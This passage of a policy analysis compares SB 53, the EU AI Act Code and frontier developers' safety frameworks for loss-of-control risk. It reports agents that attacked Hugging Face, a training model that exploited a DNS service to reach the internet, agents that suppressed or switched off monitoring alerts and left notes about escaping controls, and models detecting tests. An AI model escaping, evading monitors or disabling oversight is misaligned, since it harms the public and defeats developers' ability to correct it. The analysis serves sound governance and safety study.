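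The wording of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers also leaves a gap. The highest tier for cyberattacks lists two abilities joined by "or", so either is enough. The loss-of-control tiers describe general skill and evasion in successive sentences, without an "or", so read literally, they require both. On that reading, a model that was excellent at hiding from monitors but mediocre at long software projects wouldn't reach Tier 2, though it may still be dangerous because nobody could monitor it.

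OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement, and promises "appropriate" mitigations rather than particular safeguards for them. The full document that the AI Office receives may be more specific, and it would need to be, because the Code requires measurable tiers and an explanation of the safeguards at each one.

#### Anthropic's threshold for sabotage

Anthropic is the only one of the three to include irreversibility in its loss-of-control threshold. It is concerned about a model that many people rely on, has access to sensitive assets and could quietly sabotage something important. In the near term, it expects this risk mainly inside AI companies, where a model might influence its successor's training or the evidence about its own safety. The threshold therefore depends on a model's access and use as well as its abilities, so a company could cross it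 by giving an existing model more access.

The policy assumes that sabotage would generally be irreversible only if nobody noticed it. This is reasonable for a hidden flaw in a training program, which engineers can fix once they find it. It is less reasonable for a model that copies itself to outside servers, because the developer might notice within minutes and still never find every copy.

Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model reaches the threshold make a strong argument that its models won't commit such sabotage. Anthropic itself promises to report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and says it expects to meet the recommendation but can't guarantee it. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did.

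Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument about who leads the industry, but a weaker reason to accept a particular model's risk of escape, because a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make one's own any safer.

#### Google's move from research category to threshold

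Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had only illustrative levels for misalignment and no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1, from April 2026, replaced those levels with the stealth threshold in the table. Under its new criteria, Google may accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

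When deciding whether to accept a risk of misuse, Google also considers whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. It doesn't list this as a reason for accepting a risk of misalignment. The difference makes sense because each model adds its own risk of escape.

Google's safeguards for a stealthy model apply to external deployment and high-risk internal use, but not to further development. During training, Google requires only adequate security for the weights. This leaves out much of what could go wrong in training, as OpenAI discovered in September 2026 when a model in a training run reached the internet.

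*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement but its governance section thin, and notes that much depends on internal judgement. The criticism seems fair, because Google leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is.

#### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies set a separate threshold for AI that does AI research. Progress might become too fast for people to follow, and models would increasingly replace the human researchers who were supposed to check them.

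In Anthropic's example of a doubling of progress, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9² = 81, so progress would have doubled in speed if AI research produced an 81-fold improvement in one year.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement is much higher. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, it requires progress at five times the earlier pace, sustained for several months. Seven months at that pace would produce roughly three years of progress before the threshold applied. In Anthropic's example, a full year at that pace would produce an improvement of 9⁵, or roughly 59,000 times.

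The critique also objects that OpenAI doesn't define "several months" or explain how to compare one generation of models with another. It proposes that developers stop when a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be clearer, but someone would have to build a large set of two-month tasks and find people to do them for comparison.

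Thresholds based on the pace of progress tend to take effect late. Google's applies once a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development, and OpenAI's applies once progress has been faster for months. By then the model has been in use inside the company for some time and may have helped build its successor. Anthropic's threshold is somewhat better because it also applies if the company expects progress to double.

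### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law.

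Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

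OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording ambiguous. In the safety report published with the model, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts.

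The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thinks the framework is unambiguous and that OpenAI should have followed it or changed it before the release.

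There is some independent evidence that the text was unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis, says the High cyber level "probably" requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. If careful readers couldn't tell what the company had promised, a court might not find a clear violation.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its position fits poorly with its own legal framework, which describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company couldn't rule out that they had. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, which it can't measure definitively, it would probably have installed the safeguards. Its best answer is that no test rules anything out completely, and that several proxy tests plus expert judgement are enough.

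To win a case under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding and that its text required the safeguards. OpenAI now names a different document as its framework under the act, but in its reply to Fortune it did not deny that the Preparedness Framework was binding. It argued about what the framework meant and claimed to comply with SB 53. A clarification in a safety report might support OpenAI's reading of the text, but it isn't a substitute for amending the framework and publishing a justification.

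The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because that suit relies on other laws, it may never settle what OpenAI had to do before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Pauses in training and a shelved model

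In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached the "Critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only "High". In August, it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased.

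OpenAI slowed its model development but didn't stop it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other workloads stayed paused until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the slowdown.

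OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Monitoring is now mandatory for its most capable training runs and adds about 20% to the computing cost. On the same hardware, a 100-day run would take roughly 120 days, so a company racing its competitors might prefer not to monitor.

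On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, part of the system computers use to find each other on the internet, and gained limited outside access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is useful because it doesn't rely on each research team to build its own off switch. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem, and in July Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

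OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains only that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

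Whether either law required these decisions depends on what the companies had promised and how they judged the risks:

| Decision | Required by SB 53? | Required by the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in August | Only if its legal framework promised it | Perhaps, if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable |
| OpenAI's 11-day stop in September | Only if its legal framework promised it | Perhaps, if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable |
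| OpenAI's holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable | Yes, if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Nothing in the statute required it | Only if Anthropic judged the risk unacceptable |

The case for a legal duty to delay release is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Once OpenAI had judged the risk too high, releasing the model would have broken that promise and therefore SB 53, as well as the Code's rule on risk acceptance. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, and it might have judged the same test results acceptable. OpenAI may also hold its models to a higher standard than its framework sets, in which case neither SB 53 nor the Code required it to wait.

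A duty to pause training is harder to find. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows development to continue when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that OpenAI shouldn't continue when that risk is unacceptable. But the pledge to stop at the Critical level comes from the Preparedness Framework. If that document binds OpenAI under SB 53, a two-week pause in one kind of training may not have been enough. The Code's rule also covers development, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that isn't yet on the market.

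OpenAI presents the pauses as its own choices. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, so that cautious developers wouldn't fall behind. OpenAI would have had less need to make this argument if it had believed the law already required every developer to stop in the same situation.

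Since the summer, OpenAI has adopted stricter practices than its legal framework describes. It trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also tests the training environment's barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI would violate SB 53 by reconnecting its training runs to the internet only if it had already added the ban on live access to its framework.

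### Tests for GPT-6.2 and the outside evaluators

OpenAI tested its GPT-6.2 models for several behaviours that could lead to a loss of control. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the tests covered whether agents:

- get around explicit refusals or attack systems outside their task
- conceal the obstacles that kept them from finishing
- take destructive actions or exceed their permissions
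- carry out unauthorised requests from other agents

The last of these is especially relevant after July, when hundreds of agents joined the same attack. These tests mostly measure a model's tendencies, while OpenAI's published tiers mostly describe its capabilities. A good result can therefore make a release safer without showing which tier the model has reached.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, who will work with its internal models and systems:

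- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

Apollo's assessment deals most directly with loss of control. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. If the work started in November, it will end in March 2027, and OpenAI could release several models before then.

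OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. The difference matters for risks a company might overlook, because an employee can come across a problem nobody asked about, while an evaluator whose access was chosen for a particular study may never see it. Still, model checkpoints, training data and monitoring records provide much better evidence than a few weeks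 of testing a finished model.

### Why tests before release can mislead

Dangerous behaviour may be too rare for tests to catch. Anthropic's test runs led to intrusions once in 47,000 runs. If a model misbehaves at that rate, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a (1 − 1/47,000)^1,000, or about 98%, chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Customers who ran the model a million times a day would encounter about 21 cases daily.

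This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. It may not, because capable models can often detect a test from made-up data, inconsistent tool responses or an obstacle that seems to have been put there on purpose. A test environment that one generation of models couldn't detect may be obvious to the next, so a developer can't simply reuse last year's test.

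In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models' behaviour look worse than it was, which is the reverse of the natural worry that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being observed. These models may have treated the test as a measure of task completion and ignored the warning to get a better score.

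This isn't very reassuring, because it shows that a test can be wrong in either direction, and warnings are only one kind of restraint. But OpenAI also found that models with better test results tended to behave better in real use, so tests may be more reliable for comparing two models than for measuring how dangerous either one is. Comparing them can show that a new model is safer than the last one, but it is much less helpful for a threshold, because a company that refuses to release a model above a certain level of risk needs to know the actual level.

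OpenAI responds by combining several kinds of evidence. It runs fixed tests for known problems, watches how models behave during training and in use, and has AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. Observing real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but OpenAI gets most of that evidence about a new model after release, or at least after it has started using the model internally.

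#### Reading a model's reasoning

Many developers also monitor a model's chain of thought. If an agent writes that it will switch off a log so nobody notices, a monitoring program can stop it before it acts. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how well this works, and measures it during training and before deployment.

Chain-of-thought monitoring only works while models write down what they are really doing. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as its models become more capable. Google's framework gives chain-of-thought monitoring as its example of an extra safeguard for a stealthy model, but OpenAI's Tier 2 describes a model that can evade it. A company that relied on this safeguard would need to replace it before its models reached that level, and would need some way of noticing when they had.

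On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become before safeguards catch up. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can still monitor its models reliably. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit.

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each correct next piece of text. If a model gives two correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it throughout training, long before anyone lets the model use tools or connect to a network.

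But a lower perplexity only shows that a model predicts text better, not that it would try to escape or could. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how well they plan and act. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

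#### From test scores to safety cases

Because no single test is conclusive, developers have started to rely more on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Google requires one before deploying a model that reaches its thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

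A threshold lets a developer proceed as long as its tests don't detect a dangerous ability, but a safety case requires it to explain why the absence of a bad result is good evidence. For example, it could show that the same tests caught a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities appear with each generation of models.

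## Are disclosure and self-set limits enough for a harm that may be irreversible?

A large frontier developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

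These sanctions give companies a reason to publish honest documents and keep their promises. They do much less to stop a company from taking a small risk of an enormous, permanent harm, because both regimes leave the first judgement of that risk to the company.

### What a violation of SB 53 costs

The statute penalizes four kinds of violation, according to AGORA's copy: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, and not following one's own framework. The amount of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

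The statute has no rule for counting violations. A company that promised to test five models and tested none has probably committed five violations, for a maximum penalty of $5 million. The count is less clear if a company releases one model without a promised safeguard and leaves it on sale for 100 days. The Attorney General could argue that each day is a new violation, but legislatures that want daily penalties usually write "per day", and SB 53 doesn't include that phrase. Fortune wrote that penalties could run into the millions depending on severity and duration, although the statute mentions only severity.

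Suppose releasing a model without a promised monitor creates a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. If the company thinks the Attorney General has a 50% chance of discovering the violation and winning, the expected penalty is at most $500,000, a twentieth of the expected loss.

The company will also compare the penalty with the cost of waiting. If the monitor needs another 30 days and the model would bring in $2 million a day, waiting delays $60 million of revenue. A company that weighed only this penalty against the delayed revenue would release the model without waiting.

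The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) calls the $1 million maximum penalty high and likely to encourage compliance and documentation. This is plausible for documentation, because writing a framework costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, while not writing one risks a fine and bad publicity. But $1 million is less than a day's revenue even for the smallest company the penalty covers, so it is a poor deterrent when compliance means delaying a valuable product.

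### What the European Commission can do

Article 101 of the AI Act contains the fines. The 3% limit overtakes the €15 million limit at a turnover of €500 million, so the maximum grows with the company, while California's stays the same:

| Annual revenue (dollars or euros) | SB 53, maximum per violation | AI Act, maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | No penalty, because the company isn't a large frontier developer | 15 million |
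| 1 billion | 1 million | 30 million |
| 50 billion | 1 million | 1.5 billion |

For the largest company in the table, a 1% chance of the maximum EU fine is an expected cost of €15 million. That exceeds the €10 million expected loss from a 1% chance of €1 billion in damage, so the fine could deter the company from taking that risk. It is too small to deter the company from taking a 1% chance of €10 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of €100 billion.

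Actual fines may also be well below the maximum. The Commission can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take account of commitments the company made under the Code. The same maximum applies to a company that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model for an evaluation.

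Article 93 is more useful against irreversible harm because the Commission can use it before anyone is harmed. If the Commission's evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask the provider to add safeguards. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before taking any of these steps, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding.

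For example, the AI Office might read a Model Report on a hosted agent, run its own tests and find that the agent often switches off its own logs. The Commission could then demand a second monitor before any accident happened. But the AI Office might not receive the report until the day of release, so customers could be using the agent throughout the evaluation.

Neither a fine nor a recall repairs an irreversible harm. A fine goes to the government rather than the victims, and a recall prevents further harm only from the copies a developer can reach.

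### Other liability and California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, and some of them could cost a company far more than $1 million. People injured by a model could sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a court held a developer responsible for $1 billion in damage, the company might have to pay all of it, a much stronger reason for care than SB 53's penalty. However, victims would have to connect their losses to the model, which could be difficult if a copy had been running on unknown servers for months.

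By early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appeared to have fined a developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The most important enforcement so far has used older laws against OpenAI. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, including any notes an agent had left for later versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's controls (The Next Web, *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

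California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack. It was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that unreasonably harms or endangers a large part of the community.

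The California Attorney General's complaint also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies. That could violate SB 53, but only if the policies were part of OpenAI's framework under the act.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those events once for each of the two named defendants, the penalties would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation by both defendants, the penalties would be $5 billion. OpenAI could therefore owe much less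 under the older law than under SB 53, or far more.

According to Reuters, California is asking the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. That order may matter more than the money, because SB 53 has no such remedy. If the nuisance claim succeeds, the state could restrain development because it is dangerous, without waiting for deaths. But the court would have to decide after an attack what safe testing requires.

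OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, but this doesn't settle whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate. No court has ruled on the claims, and the 80 losses of control are OpenAI's own count, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

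### The case for disclosure and self-set limits

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he agreed with its author that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

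SB 53 also covers only very large models, so Newsom's objection about size applies to the law he signed. But a mistake about which models to cover does less damage in a disclosure law. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, the developer has to write some unnecessary documents, whereas a law that bans releases might deprive the public of a useful product.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave the new approach its motto, "trust but verify". In a Carnegie report on implementing it, Singer and colleagues defend the approach as a way to ease an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may not work but waiting may expose society to serious risks.

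The argument for letting companies set their own limits is strongest where the science of testing is least developed. If California had written a particular test for self-replication into law in 2024, models might by now recognise the test and behave differently during it. Companies would still have to run it, and some might treat a pass as proof of safety. Under SB 53, a company can replace a bad test as soon as its researchers discover the problem. Companies also have most of the expertise, unreleased models and computing power that good tests require.

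Disclosure can also reveal which practices work. If five companies publish their thresholds and one repeatedly catches dangerous behaviour that the others miss, the others can copy its methods, and legislators can eventually make those methods compulsory. A uniform rule would produce less of this information because every company would do the same thing.

After working on the Carnegie report, some contributors took jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services. It makes sense for people with this expertise to move between such jobs, but the moves are relevant when judging a proposal to trust AI companies. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step, and want California to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

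### The case against

The obvious problem is that developers judge themselves. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 basically asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and follow it. The Code requires more, but the company still makes the first judgement and can sell the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Self-set limits can fail even when a company is honest. Suppose three teams independently estimate a model's annual risk of escape at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, and the company accepts anything below 1%. Managers who want to release the model can find good reasons to trust the two lower estimates, while an outside regulator with nothing to gain from the release might pay more attention to the highest.

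In practice, the government also has little ability to verify what companies report. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively, and the court hasn't decided who is right. But if the Attorney General has trouble getting details about a famous attack even with a subpoena, the state is unlikely to learn much about an unpublicized incident from a company's short summaries. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. KQED observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that didn't disclose it.

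Even promises that a company keeps may not protect anyone, because it could truthfully report that it monitored every agent, as promised, and still lose control of one. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

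The evidence may also come too late. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study each crash before the next one. If the first serious loss of control is permanent, there may be no chance to apply the lesson.

Defenders of SB 53 can reasonably reply that near misses, such as OpenAI's 80 losses of control, provide evidence before a disaster. But SB 53 mostly requires reports only after someone is hurt, so it leaves out many of the near misses this approach depends on. A state can require companies to report escapes without knowing how to prevent them, so uncertain science doesn't explain the omission. The San Francisco Public Press gave another reason for the law's gaps, reporting that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

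#### When is it worth waiting for evidence?

The dispute partly depends on how likely and how large the harm is. Suppose legislators can choose between two safety rules, only one of which works, and a year of disclosures would show them which. Choosing the wrong rule now would waste $200 million, so guessing would waste $100 million on average. Without a working rule, there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster during the year.

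| Cost of the disaster | Expected loss from waiting a year | Expected saving from guessing now |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

For the smaller disaster, waiting is better, because acting on a guess would save $5 million but waste an expected $100 million. For the larger one, even acting on a guess would save 50 times what it would waste. This reasoning doesn't depend on the precautionary principle, because it only compares expected costs.

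But the 0.1% is invented. If the chance of the $10 trillion disaster were one in a million, the expected loss from waiting would fall to $10 million, and waiting would again be better. People who think a permanent loss of control is extremely unlikely can therefore reasonably prefer disclosure, but anyone who puts the annual chance near 0.1% should want some binding limits now, even imperfect ones. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These employees may be wrong, but they probably know more about unreleased models than most of the legislators who have to decide.

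Legislators could also set binding rules while still gathering evidence, by requiring outside checks now and revising them every year as companies disclose more. Disclosure and self-set limits seem adequate for harms that people can repair. They also seem useful for learning about irreversible harms, but not enough by themselves when a model might cause one, because the company can take that risk without outside approval.

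### Stronger designs

Several bills and proposals would give someone else more control over a release, or at least a better chance to check it:

| Design | What it would add before release | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A shutdown capability, and a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | "Unreasonable" is vague |
| RAISE Act as passed | A similar ban | The same |
| RAISE Act as amended | A more detailed framework, but no ban | The company still decides |
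| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | A model may be on sale for months before an audit |
| SB 813 | Certificates from private verifiers | Verifiers may compete to be lenient |
| AB 1405 | Registration and standards for auditors | It doesn't make developers hire one |
| Mandatory safety cases | A written argument for safety before training continues | Nobody can yet make these arguments rigorous |
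| Licensing | Approval from a regulator | Regulators may be slow and lack expertise |

#### SB 1047

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in June 2024, before legislators softened it further. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down and a written safety plan that named specific tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and install reasonable safeguards. The developer couldn't have used the model commercially or offered it to the public if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

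The penalties were also much larger than SB 53's, at up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. If there had been harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could also have ordered the developer to delete the model and its weights.

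The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. This protected people who download open models, but the switch would have been useless once a model had copied itself elsewhere. It would still have helped if the developer noticed a problem early enough to contain it.

Opponents of the ban could fairly complain that a company might not know whether a risk was unreasonable until a court decided, possibly years later. A cautious company might then hold back a safe and useful model. However, courts already judge whether people took reasonable care in medicine, construction and many other fields. The committee argued that the required assessments broadly matched what developers claimed to do anyway, and that the ban would apply only in extreme cases. Vagueness is therefore a better reason to write guidance on what counts as unreasonable than to have no standard.

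The bill was controversial even among Democrats. Eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening against it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

#### The RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

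New York's amended law is similar to California's, so companies can follow one set of procedures in both states. But if the shared rule is weak, having it in two states gives the public little extra protection. New York requires more detail, which helps somewhat, but a company can still meet that requirement by describing very limited commitments in detail.

#### Audits and private verifiers

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An outside auditor can discover that a company skipped a test or misreported a result. California now has to learn of such failures from a whistleblower or a lawsuit. The prospect of an audit may also make companies more careful before release.

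An annual audit can still come too late. If auditors visit every January and a company releases a model in February, they may not examine that release for 11 months. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own rules also can't fix bad rules. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 avoided the timing problem by requiring a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. The objection is that a shortage of qualified auditors could delay releases. Some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the developers of the most powerful models, according to Reuters.

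Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the Attorney General would approve private verifiers to certify models, and a certified developer would have a defence against some lawsuits over harm from its model. Private verifiers can hire experts and change their standards faster than a legislature can. But they would depend on developers for business, so a verifier that rejected too many models might lose customers to a more lenient one. The legal defence could make this worse, because certified developers would have less to fear from lawsuits, which are one of the few sanctions that grow with the damage.

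AB 1405 would address part of this problem by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and follow standards of conduct, and by letting the public report auditors' misconduct. This would make audits more trustworthy, but the bill doesn't require frontier developers to have their models audited. It would work best alongside a law that did.

#### Mandatory safety cases

In September, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. This suits loss of control better than a rule that begins at release, because a model can escape during training. But as OpenAI concedes, safety cases aren't yet very rigorous, and a long document could make a weak argument look stronger than it is. The requirement would be a kind of licence for training if a regulator had to approve the safety case, but a more demanding version of a framework if the company approved its own.

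#### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer couldn't release a model, or perhaps even train it, until a regulator approved it. Governments already license medicines, airliners and nuclear power plants this way. The June 2024 committee analysis stressed that SB 1047 would not create such a system, which suggests the idea was unpopular with legislators.

Licensing is the only design in the table that necessarily takes the final decision away from the developer and its chosen auditors. If a regulator found that a model could copy itself to outside servers, it could refuse a license while the model was still in a sandbox, and nobody would have to prove afterwards that the company had been careless.

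The main objection to licensing is that the regulator might not be good at it. AI companies can usually pay experts more than a government can, and a regulator without enough experts would either approve whatever it received or take months over each model. Large companies could afford to wait, but start-ups might run out of money. Cautious officials might also block useful models, because the public would blame them for a disaster but rarely for delaying a model that would have helped to discover a medicine. And a licensing requirement in California or the EU wouldn't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing an equally dangerous model.

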